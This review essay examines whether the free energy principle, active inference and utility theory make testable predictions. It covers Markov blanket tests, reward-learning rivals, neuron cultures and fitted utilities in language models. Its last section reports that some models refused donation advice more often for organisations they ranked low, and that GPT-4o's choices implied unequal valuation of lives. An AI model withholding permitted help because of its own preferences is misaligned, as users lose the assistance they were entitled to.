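*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López, Heins and colleagues, 2022) later tested two small systems that behave less simply. The first is a linked pair of Lorenz systems, which are sets of three equations known for their chaotic behaviour. Friston and others had found a blanket there by approximating the system's probabilities with a bell curve, but there was no blanket without the approximation. The second is a network of six on–off units. It had an exact blanket when the units influenced each other equally. When they didn't, the inside and outside tended to depend on each other more the further the network was from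 thermodynamic equilibrium. This is a bad sign for the principle because living things stay far from equilibrium, but results from six variables can't establish what happens in systems with thousands.

### A modelling tool or a physical boundary?

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, trace some of the confusion to the term. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning about probabilities. In a version of Pearl's alarm example, a burglar or a cat can cause movement, and movement can set off an alarm. Once we know that something moved, learning that it was the cat doesn't change the probability that the alarm rang. Movement separates the cat from the alarm statistically, but it isn't a physical barrier between them.

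Bruineberg and colleagues call this sort of blanket a *Pearl blanket*. They distinguish it from a *Friston blanket*, which is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and the world, such as a cell membrane. They argue that moving from the first to the second requires further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't supply. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* replies that there is a continuum between the two. Even so, placing a particular blanket on that continuum requires evidence.

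Evidence that a system has a Markov blanket is weak if a researcher can choose the boundary after seeing the data. Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, argue that the free energy principle is just a way of extending Bayesian inference to everything by drawing blankets. A modeller who divides a system into inside, boundary and outside can describe the inside as inferring the outside. With 20 components, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign them to the inside, boundary or outside, so some boundaries may look like blankets by chance.

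*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes an algorithm that avoids searching through every possibility by assuming that a simpler description of the system has a Markov blanket. This could be a good way to find useful groupings, but when the algorithm returns a blanket, that is no evidence that the system had one.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a published comment on Raja's paper, accepts that the paper's argument is valid but says that it has a flawed premise and that later work on the principle supports a reply. Defenders could also apply the principle to more systems by accepting approximate blankets, which leave some dependence between inside and outside. But unless someone limits how much dependence may remain, no system could fail to meet the blanket condition.

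### A test on self-replicating spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested the blanket condition on simulated spots that behave a little like organisms. In the Gray–Scott model, a chemical called the activator makes more of itself by consuming another, the substrate, which the simulation continually replenishes. Both chemicals diffuse. With suitable settings, the activator gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die.

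For each spot, Pearson measured the average activator level in its core and in a ring just outside its edge. The boundary variable was the *flux*, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the edge. If the flux is a Markov blanket, then among spots with the same flux, knowing the core level should not help predict the ring level.

The core and ring levels had a correlation of about −0.24, and allowing for flux reduced it only to about −0.19. The square of a correlation is the share of variance two quantities share, so allowing for flux removed about 38–40% of the shared variance. Allowing for a blanket should remove nearly all of it. Results were similar across three sets of runs (2,500 runs in total) and in one long run.

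A correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so Pearson also estimated conditional mutual information. This quantity is zero only if the core and the ring are independent once we know the boundary variable. The last column of the table gives the correlation that would amount to the same dependence if the quantities followed bell curves.

| What we know about the boundary | Dependence between core and ring (nats) | Equivalent correlation |
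|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 | 0.37 |
| Flux | 0.130 | 0.48 |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 | 0.34 |

Knowing the flux made the core and the ring *more* dependent. The burglar alarm helps explain why. A power surge, which has nothing to do with movement, can also set it off. If the alarm has rung and we learn there was no surge, movement becomes more likely. Statisticians call a common effect like the alarm a *collider*, and knowing its state links causes that were otherwise unrelated. Flux is a common effect of the levels on the two sides of the edge, because diffusion depends on the difference between them. If we knew from the flux that the inside level was exactly 0.2 higher than the outside level, we could work out either from the other.

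The concentrations at the edge are not a difference of this kind. Knowing them did reduce the dependence, but only by about a fifth.

Pearson considered more ordinary explanations, including crowding, the age of the spots and the method of outlining them. None accounted for the dependence. The one exception was among touching spots that a second outlining method had to separate, where conditioning on flux reduced a small dependence from 0.039 to 0.017 nats. Averaging the patterns inside and outside the spots can't have created the dependence either, because if the two averages are dependent given the flux, the full patterns must be at least as dependent. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the boundary, where a more detailed description might have accounted for more of the dependence.

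The spots did better on two other features that Friston has associated with blankets, though both results are weak evidence. A spot typically moved only about 3% of its radius in the time that the background chemistry takes to settle, so its boundary was fairly stable, but the flux changed about as fast as the level outside. Substrate flowed in and activator flowed out in all of the roughly 96,000 observations, which resembles an organism feeding and acting on its surroundings. Diffusion could hardly have gone the other way, however, because Pearson's method identifies spots as regions with a lot of activator, where the reaction has used up the substrate.

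### The band that did screen

Pearson then asked how much of the surroundings we would have to know about before the core told us nothing about what lay beyond. The new boundary was the flux plus averages of both chemicals in a band around the spot. For comparison, Pearson drew disks of the same size in the gaps between spots and repeated the measurements. The table gives the remaining dependence in nats, and values at or below zero are noise in the estimates. (The first value for spots differs from the earlier 0.130 because Pearson measured the outside level slightly differently.)

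| Width of band in pixels | 0 (flux only) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Disks in empty gaps | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

A spot's radius is about 21 pixels, so a band about one radius thick does screen the core from what lies beyond. But a band of 16 pixels was enough for the empty disks, so the screening is mostly a property of diffusing chemicals and would occur around any patch. Only the extra thickness that the spots needed, about 8 pixels, is related to the spots themselves.

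Pearson also constructed a variational free energy for the spots. On average, it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might expect of an organism. But its curve had a correlation of 0.93 with the curve of a much cruder measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile. The equations governing the chemicals contain no beliefs, and Pearson concludes that the free energy curve is not evidence of inference.

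### May a defender choose that band?

A defender of the principle could say that Pearson tried the wrong boundary first and then found the right one. This is reasonable up to a point, because the definition of a blanket doesn't require it to be thin, and we might expect a thick one if chemicals influence only their immediate surroundings. Pearson accepts that the result is compatible with this, and claims only that the thin boundaries failed.

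However, Pearson tried several widths using a method fixed beforehand, so anyone who now says the blanket is 24 pixels thick is fitting the claim to the results. The defender could turn it into a prediction by saying how thick the band should be when the chemicals spread faster or decay more slowly, and then running new simulations. Pearson avoided the same mistake by keeping flux as the main boundary variable even after the edge concentrations did better.

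The defender would also have to beat a baseline model. The empty disks are a serious problem here, because the claim that spots have Markov blankets is true of the gaps between them in the same way. A more interesting prediction would concern the extra 8 pixels, for example that this extra width grows before a spot divides.

For such a test to count, the defender has to specify in advance where the inside ends and the outside begins, which quantities describe the boundary, and whether those quantities cover a single instant, as Pearson's did, or some of the past as well. If the blanket only has to be approximate, the defender also has to say how much dependence is too much. Pearson treats less than 0.01 nats as good enough for approximate screening, which still allows a correlation of up to 0.14. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) proposes measuring screening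 on a scale from 0 to 1 at each point in space. That would describe partial blankets more precisely, but someone would still have to choose a passing score.

A defender might object instead that the principle never applied to the spots, because its derivation assumes random fluctuations and the equations for Pearson's chemicals include none. Researchers could check whether this matters by adding noise to the simulation and repeating the test with the same boundaries.

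## Does active inference predict anything that rival models do not?

Researchers can test active inference models against people's choices without settling whether brains have Markov blankets. The models calculate an expected free energy for each plan and predict that the agent will tend to follow the plan with the lowest value. But a correct prediction supports active inference over its rivals only if the rivals predict something else.

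### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores beliefs in light of what an agent has already observed. Expected free energy scores an action in light of what the agent expects to observe if it takes that action. In the form that Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) use in *Active inference and the two-step task*, the score for an action a is

G(a) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − E[D(beliefs after o ‖ beliefs before o)],

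where o is the outcome, E is an average over the outcomes the agent expects from the action, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distribution p(o | C) encodes preferences, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent wants more. The first term is therefore low when the action is likely to bring about what the agent wants. The second is low when the outcome should change the agent's beliefs a lot, so it favours actions that yield information.

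Gershman describes how preferences enter the formula through a change of interpretation. If we simply apply free energy to the future, the probability in the first term is the agent's prediction for each outcome, and the agent favours predictable outcomes. Given one lever that never delivers food and another that delivers it half the time, the first term would give the useless lever an advantage of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because its outcome is certain. Active inference modellers usually read the probability as a preference instead, which makes the working lever better. This reading is an auxiliary assumption, and without it the agent would have no reason to look for food.

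### Two levers and a light

Suppose a mouse has two levers and can press only one of them, once. One lever delivers cheese with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the mouse has no idea which is which. It can press a lever straight away, or it can first look at a light that shows which lever is better. Looking at the light produces no cheese.

A mouse that maximizes its immediate reward will press, because pressing has a 50% chance of producing cheese and looking has none.

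Now suppose an active inference mouse has a preference of 0.6 for cheese and 0.4 for no cheese. If it presses a lever, the result will move its belief that this lever is the better one from 50% to either 80% or 20%, which is an information gain of 0.193 nats. If it looks at the light, it will become certain which lever is better, which is a gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

| Action | Preference term | Information term | Expected free energy |
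|---|---|---|---|
| Press a lever | 0.714 | −0.193 | 0.521 |
| Look at the light | 0.916 | −0.693 | 0.223 |

Looking has the lower score, so this mouse checks the light. The result depends on how strongly it prefers cheese. With preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, pressing scores 1.01 and looking scores 1.61, so the mouse presses.

That calculation covers only the next step, but active inference agents usually score whole plans. Over two steps, the mouse with the strong preference can press and then wait, which scores 3.31, or look and then press, which scores 2.15. It looks first because the lower score is better. The better chance of cheese accounts for 0.66 of the 1.16 difference, and the information accounts for the other 0.50. The mouse would therefore look first even if it placed no value on information.

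A mouse that maximizes reward and plans ahead also looks, since looking first raises its chance of cheese from 0.5 to 0.8. Gershman makes the general point that anyone who plans a series of decisions has a reason to gather information that will improve the later ones. Valuing information is therefore not a distinctive prediction of active inference. Even a mouse that doesn't plan will look if it gets a large enough bonus for information. For example, if each nat is worth two pieces of cheese to it, pressing is worth 0.5 + 2 × 0.193 = 0.89 pieces and looking is worth 2 × 0.693 = 1.39.

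An experimenter could tell some of these mice apart by making the information useless. Suppose the mouse has already pressed a lever, will never see the levers again, and has to give up a crumb of cheese to look at the light. A mouse that plans only to get cheese won't give up the crumb. An active inference mouse might, but so might a mouse with an information bonus.

### Exchanging rewards for beliefs

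Active inference is hard to test in large part because modellers can easily translate it into reward terms and back. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) shows how to replace rewards with prior beliefs about the states the agent will occupy. For example, an agent that believes it will be well fed finds hunger surprising and acts to avoid it.

The translation is simple for single outcomes. We make each outcome's probability proportional to e^u(o), where u(o) is its utility. If cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has a utility of 0, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and their logarithms differ by 1, as the utilities do. Leaving information aside, the two agents then rank every action the same way. Gershman calls the result a "notational variant" of ordinary Bayesian decision theory.

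Friston and colleagues use a standard problem to illustrate how beliefs can replace rewards. A car has to park partway up a hillside but is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first go up the opposite slope and gather speed on the way down. A reinforcement learner would receive a reward for parking in the right place. Their agent instead believes that it will end up parked there and infers which actions would make this come true.

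Some proponents of active inference prefer to explain behaviour by prior beliefs rather than value because they find the usual account circular, since it says that behaviour maximizes value and defines value as whatever behaviour maximizes. We can ask how learning or natural selection produced an animal's prior beliefs, but biologists can ask the same question about rewards. Inferring an animal's prior beliefs from its behaviour is also as circular as inferring its values that way.

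Friston and colleagues also argue that some prior beliefs don't correspond to any value function. For example, a walking person's legs keep returning to the same positions. If she always moved to a position with a higher value, each position would have to be worth more than itself. This is a limitation of theories that assign values only to positions, but a modeller could avoid it by rewarding each completed stride.

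If we take literally the claim that preferences are expectations, it makes a testable prediction that people will expect what they want more than their evidence warrants. Gershman notes that people born into poverty may have every reason to expect to go without basic goods, though they don't want to. The review *Prediction in action* lists reliance on "optimistically biased prior beliefs" among the predictions that only active inference makes. Researchers could test this by having people bet on outcomes they care about. Many active inference models don't make this prediction, though. In Gijsen's model, for example, the agent's estimate of how often an option pays off is separate from its preference for being paid.

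### The dark room

A well-known objection is that animals that minimize surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen to them. The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the animal expects, which Friston and colleagues attribute to its prior beliefs. If a mouse's model assigns a probability of 1% to being in the dark with no food, each moment in the room has a surprise of −ln 0.01 = 4.6 nats. For a cave-dwelling animal whose model assigns it 90%, the surprise is 0.1 nats, so the mouse should leave and the cave-dweller should stay.

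Expected free energy gives the mouse another reason to leave, because it soon has nothing left to learn in the room but can still learn from the world outside. This is enough to make the mouse leave only if it doesn't prefer the room too strongly.

These replies show that minimizing surprise needn't keep an animal in the dark room, but whether the theory predicts that the animal will leave depends on the figure of 1%. As with any generative model, that figure has to come from something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. A biologist who derived it from how long each species survives without food could make a falsifiable prediction about which animals would leave.

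### Which behaviour is optimal under some prior?

The complete class theorem, which defenders of coherence arguments also cite, makes it even easier to find beliefs that fit. As Friston and colleagues state it, every decision rule that no other rule dominates is optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and loss function, and possibly for more than one.

Suppose the mouse loses a tenth of a piece of cheese by looking at the light. If it looks and then presses the better lever, it can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 pieces. If it always presses the left lever without looking, it can expect 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is its confidence that the left lever is the better one. Pressing left without looking is therefore optimal when p is above 5/6. An observer can explain either choice by assuming that the mouse is unsure if it looks and confident if it doesn't.

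The theorem doesn't cover every behaviour if the payoffs are fixed. A mouse that looks at the light and then presses the worse lever gets 0.1 whichever lever is better. No prior makes this the best choice for a mouse that wants cheese. But if the observer can also change what the mouse wants, she can say that it dislikes cheese. This is the familiar problem of telling whether an agent has a different goal or is making an error.

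Some researchers welcome this flexibility. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, cite the theorem as a strength of Bayesian approaches because it means we can in principle describe any behaviour in terms of the priors that explain it. Others see this flexibility as a problem for predictive processing, the broader view that the brain works by predicting its input and reducing its errors. Litwin and Miłkowski (2020), in *Unification by Fiat*, argued that predictive processing fails to give general, simple and systematic explanations. In *Testable or bust* (2022), Miłkowski and Litwin went further, arguing that its users can model even impossible phenomena by making flexible adjustments. They concluded that it is a computational framework, not a unifying theory. In a summary of that paper, they write that the complete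 class theorem "may be largely responsible for the modeling mess".

Both sides agree that a suitable prior will almost always exist, so finding one is not evidence for the theory. A fitted prior can still be informative if it predicts something else. Gijsen and colleagues mention studies in which the parameters fitted to a person's choices were correlated over time and may have helped to predict later psychiatric symptoms, neither of which the fitting guaranteed.

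### The two-step task

Gijsen and colleagues tested active inference on existing data from a popular experiment. A participant first chooses between two options. One leads to room B 70% of the time and to room C 30%, and the other does the reverse. In either room, she then chooses between two more options, each of which gives a reward with a probability that drifts over time.

The design can reveal whether people plan. Suppose a participant picks the option that usually leads to room B, ends up in room C by chance, and wins. If she repeats whatever worked, she will make the same first choice again, but if she takes the odds into account, she will switch to the option that usually leads to C. The standard model for this task is a form of reinforcement learning that combines both strategies.

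The researchers fitted this model and several versions of active inference to four published datasets. In one dataset, the stakes were electric shocks to the participant or someone else, instead of missed payments. The table shows the estimated share of people whose choices active inference described better. AIC and BIC are two standard ways of penalizing models for extra parameters.

| Dataset | Participants | Share by AIC | Share by BIC |
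|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 86% | 82% |
| Spaceship | 21 | 89% | 87% |
| Online | 197 | 43% | 68% |
| Shock (two conditions) | 36 | 50% and 41% | 66% and 65% |

Active inference did clearly better in the two smallest datasets. In the others, the winner depended on the choice of penalty.

Active inference probably succeeds more because of how the model learns than because it seeks information. The active inference models keep a probability distribution over how often each option yields a reward, while the reinforcement learner keeps a single number. In the Magic Carpet and Spaceship data, the advantage of active inference correlated with a measure of how much people planned, at 0.71 and 0.63. Its correlations with the parameter for valuing reward over information were weaker, at −0.35 and −0.45, and the first could easily be due to chance.

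People in these two datasets also tended to switch away from a first choice a few trials after it had led to the usual room, whether or not they had won. They may have been deliberately sampling the other room. Simulated active inference agents did this too, but much less than people did. Even agents with the parameters of the most information-sensitive participants did it less than people. The simulated reinforcement learners didn't do it at all, as expected from a model with no information bonus.

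The two models also differ in how they plan and learn. The planning part of the reinforcement learner values a room by its best option, while the active inference model adds up the scores of both. Gijsen and colleagues acknowledge that the different learning rules prevent a direct comparison of how the models choose, and they call their work a proof of principle. A fairer rival would learn the same way as the active inference model and have an information bonus, but use rewards instead of prior preferences.

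### Paying a ranger for information

Zhang and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 25 people as they chose between two paths to collect apples over 120 trials. The left path always gave 6 apples. The right path gave between 0 and 12, with an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random from trial to trial, but on some trials participants could give a ranger one apple to find out which context they were in, and they nearly always did.

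This is what active inference predicts, but a planner who cares only about apples would do the same. If the contexts are equally likely, both paths give an average of 6 apples to someone who doesn't ask. Someone who asks can take the right path in the good context and the left path in the bad one, for an average of

0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 6.8.

Active inference also fitted the choices better than two reinforcement learning models, according to BIC. It had five adjustable parameters and its rivals had two and three, but BIC penalizes extra parameters, so their number alone doesn't explain the result. The more important difference is that three of its parameters separately weight the apples, information about the current context, and information about the rewards in each context, while neither rival has a parameter for the value of information. With these weights free to vary, the active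 inference model is very similar to a reward learner with two information bonuses, but the study didn't include such a learner.

The brain recordings don't settle the question either. When participants chose a path, expected free energy and its reward component alone were both correlated with activity in the rostral middle frontal gyrus, towards the front of the brain, at the same level of statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues report that the correlations were generally stronger for expected free energy, which is some evidence that the brain combines reward with information. But a reward learner with an information bonus would combine them too, and the researchers didn't check the recordings for the values it would compute.

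### Behaviour that the models could not fit

Some active inference models rule out some behaviour. Poschl (2025), in *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, simulated agents that chose among four actions in each of 400 trials. Two were gambles, one gave a hint about which gamble was better, and one did nothing. Poschl fitted three active inference models to 320 trials at a time and tested them on the other 80.

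Some of the simulated agents used Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action from experience. The fitted active inference models predicted these agents' actions no better than guessing. Their average log-likelihoods on the 80 test trials were between −110 and −116, while giving each of the four actions a probability of a quarter would have scored 80 × ln(1/4) = −110.9.

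The failure is most informative for the agents that explored 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value. If they explored by picking any of the four actions at random, someone who knew their rule and could track their estimates would have scored about −28. Their behaviour had plenty of structure that the active inference models missed. The other Q-learning agents chose much more randomly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, they would have chosen an action with an estimated value of 1 only 48% of the time, even when the other three had estimated values of 0. Perhaps no model could have predicted those agents well.

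Poschl didn't fit a Q-learning model for comparison. The three models that failed also had only one to four free parameters each and fixed assumptions about how the task worked. A modeller who could change those assumptions might well have found a version that fitted. So the result shows that these three models make falsifiable claims, but not that active inference in general does.

The same study gives a reason for caution in interpreting fitted parameters as an agent's actual beliefs or confidence. One model has two settings for how decisively the agent acts, one for stable conditions and one for changeable ones. Poschl generated data with settings of 4 and 2, and this model fitted the data far better than the others. Yet in the example Poschl examined in detail, the fitted values were 5 and 5, the highest values the search allowed. Another of the models scored worse than a simpler one,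 even on data it had generated.

### Rat neurons in a dish

The most direct attempt to test free energy minimization in living tissue is *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, who included Friston, grew neurons from the brains of rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes.

The experiment used two hidden sources, each randomly on or off every second. Thirty-two of the electrodes delivered pulses that mixed the sources. Sixteen electrodes copied source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25% probability, and the other sixteen did the reverse. The task resembles separating two voices at a party when every microphone picks up both. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2.

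Isomura and colleagues modelled the culture as a simple network in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total into a response between 0 and 1. Such a unit can be read as applying Bayes' rule. Suppose a source is equally likely to be on or off, and each of three inputs is active with probability 0.75 if it is on and 0.25 if it is off. Each active input multiplies the odds that the source is on by 3, and each silent one divides them by 3. If two are active and one is silent, the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A unit that adds ln 3 for each active input, subtracts ln 3 for each silent one and applies the curve also gives 0.75. Making the unit more excitable has the same effect as a stronger prior belief that the source is on.

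The researchers tested this last idea with drugs. One drug made the neurons more excitable and another made them less excitable, and both interfered with learning. In simulations, the network also learned poorly when its prior probability for each source was 0.8 or 0.2 instead of the correct 0.5.

They then used the first 10 sessions to predict the other 90. They fitted the network to the early responses and worked out a quantity that its activity reduces, which has the same mathematical form as variational free energy. They assumed that the connections between neurons change in a way that reduces the same quantity, and calculated how the connections should develop. The prediction error for the connection strengths stayed below 4%, and they report predicting more than 80% of the responses in the final session.

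The 4% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is a ratio of squared quantities, which allows a typical discrepancy of up to a fifth of the size of the strengths. The researchers also estimated the strengths by fitting the same network model to the later responses, rather than measuring them directly, so the prediction of the responses themselves is better evidence. The reported results include no baseline that assumes nothing changes after session 10, or that the connections follow some other learning rule, though either would have been useful.

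The experiment did test something, because the assumption that activity and connections reduce the same quantity could have been false, and the cultures could have developed differently. But a neuroscientist who had never heard of free energy could have written down the same network, made the same assumption and reached the same predictions. If those predictions had failed, researchers could have tried another network and found the free energy that matches it. Isomura and colleagues accept that the principle can arguably describe any biological data and that finding such a match isn't enough to validate it, but they argue that predicting later sessions is enough. The successful predictions are good evidence for their network model, and they show that thinking in terms of free energy can suggest hypotheses worth testing.

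The experiment also did not test expected free energy, because the neurons could not influence the pulses they received and so had no actions to choose between. In *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that such cultures lack a brain's architecture and structured sensory input. But they describe experiments in which a culture controls a simulated animal, and the animal's experiences determine the stimulation the culture receives. A similar arrangement could test whether neurons seek out informative input.

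### Experiments that could separate the theories

*Prediction in action* concludes that the evidence is broadly consistent with some predictions of active inference but that support remains "fragmentary", mainly because most studies weren't designed to distinguish active inference from other theories. The review lists several predictions as unique to the theory, including that people will choose the more informative of two options with the same utility. But a reward learner with an information bonus would do this too, as in the mouse example.

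The size of the bonus might be more revealing. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that every payoff probability is equally likely for some option, and the option then pays off half the time. The formula for expected information gain gives these values for one more try:

| Tries so far | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.110 |
| 8 | 0.048 |
| 18 | 0.024 |

Gijsen and colleagues describe rival models with simpler bonuses. One gives a fixed bonus to the least explored option, and another changes the bonus in proportion to how often the person has tried the option. An experimenter could measure how much money people give up to try an option again and compare the results with the pattern each model predicts. The strength of people's preferences would stretch or shrink the curve that active inference predicts without changing its shape. Forgetting would change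 the shape, so the experimenter would have to measure it separately beforehand.

People usually choose rewarding options more often, which makes it hard to tell whether they want the reward or the information. Gijsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Horvath and others that addressed this by withholding the results of some choices. People's choices were sensitive to an information bonus calculated with the active inference formula. This is encouraging for the formula, but a reward learner that used it would make the same predictions.

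The predictions about movement may be riskier. In active inference accounts of motor control, the brain starts a movement by predicting how the limb will feel once it has moved. Signals that the limb is still at rest contradict this prediction, so the brain must first weaken those signals. The account in *Prediction in action* therefore predicts a general drop in sensitivity early on, without which the movement can't begin. If people started moving with no such drop, the account would be wrong. Litwin and Miłkowski ask for this kind of detail when they argue that predictive processing gets its experimental content from specific claims about how levels of the brain exchange messages.

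## Do today's AI systems behave as these theories say agents should?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, are convenient for testing theories of agency because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times without earlier answers affecting later ones. With some models, they can also record the internal activity behind each answer. Most direct tests so far concern utility maximization or the ascription of goals.

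### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked each model which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

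Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of each outcome varies at random around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

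They fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. For larger models, the predictions were more accurate and cycles, which no ranking can represent, were rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Frequent cycles or poor predictions would have counted against the hypothesis that a model's choices follow one noisy ranking, and the weaker results for small models show that the hypothesis could have failed these tests.

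Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and subject.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the fitted utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its prizes, which the theory requires it to equal. The fitted utilities also partly predicted free-form answers. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire.

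These results support utility maximization as a summary of the models' choices. They don't show that the models *want* anything, because a model can rank things consistently without preferring any of them. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked models to put organisations in alphabetical order, which they did almost perfectly. A utility function would fit those answers too, even though they give no reason to think the models value organisations whose names come earlier in the alphabet.

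The obvious baseline explanation is that a model has learned from its training text how people tend to rate such outcomes, and its answers consistently reflect this. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models grow, which the baseline also predicts, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. The baseline could also explain some of their more alarming results, such as GPT-4o's choices implying that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a bias could do harm wherever people rely on a model's judgement, even if the model has no goal of saving Japanese people.

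### Wording, order and forced answers

Since the models had to answer "A" or "B", their choices might reflect the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options and buried the questions in records of software work. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with one another, while randomly generated utilities did not.

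The order of the options had a clearer effect. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference when the model has to choose. They therefore averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split. This made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fitting.

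The test with other sums makes this explanation more than an excuse, but a model with a habit of answering "A" that only a strong preference can override would behave in the same way. A model that is truly indifferent at $3,000 should no longer be indifferent at $3,100. If the model kept answering "A" in both orders over a wide range of sums, that would suggest either this habit or a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes, and assigning a single utility to each option would misrepresent the model in either case.

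A harder test is to ask about preferences in different ways. A model can choose between two options, score each out of ten or say what each is worth in money, and one utility function should fit all the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether a single utility function, measured in money, can do this, and concludes that the judgments are not consistent. Comparing the answers is difficult partly because pairwise choices and scores don't automatically share a scale, so researchers also need assumptions about how a model turns utilities into scores.

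### One ranking or several?

Cycles can arise even when every underlying ranking is consistent. Suppose three people rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a language model's answers similarly come from several rankings, perhaps because it learned from text by people with conflicting values.

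Chawla and colleagues gave seven fairly small models 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings, both orders of the options and random labels. They then tested for strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it chooses A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates.

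In nearly all cases, the models violated this condition more than chance would explain. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

This refutes any single ranking with the same amount of noise for every item. Mazeika's model lets the noise differ between items, so it can violate the condition even with a single ranking. For example, if A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the formula gives 60% for A over B, 84% for B over C and only 69% for A over C. But the model can't produce a cycle of majorities, because the outcome with the higher average must win more than half the time. The athlete,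 the executive and the old woman do form such a cycle, but a single example picked from the 19,600 possible triples could be due to chance. The share of triples that form reliable majority cycles would therefore be a better test of Mazeika's model than the measure Chawla and colleagues used.

Their own model, which mixes up to five rankings, usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. Its advantage was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The estimated number of rankings varied widely. For the moral dilemmas, it was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, though the method was less reliable in simulations with five rankings.

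Cycles also appeared in the factual tasks, where values have no role. One model placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. So some apparent conflicts of value may be confusion. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet confirmed by other means that the separate rankings exist.

### Do the preferences affect anything else?

If a model's utilities guide its behaviour, they should predict what it does when no one is asking about its preferences. Slama and colleagues tested this on five advanced models, using 72 organisations that a user might donate to. They established each model's preferences by asking about every pair of organisations, then, in separate conversations, asked it to help a user.

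When the user asked which of two organisations to support, the models' recommendations closely matched their stated preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 for the two rankings. The models also refused more often to give donation advice when it involved organisations they ranked low. A model whose preferences didn't carry over to new conversations would have shown neither pattern. But "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and a learned association between an organisation and approval would be enough to answer both.

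Slama and colleagues then had the models answer reading-comprehension questions, telling them that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named organisation. Two models did slightly better for organisations they preferred, one tended to do worse for them, and two showed no clear pattern. The largest improvement was from 88.9% to 89.5%. They found no effect on harder tasks that required several steps and software tools, although the experiment was too small to detect a slight one.

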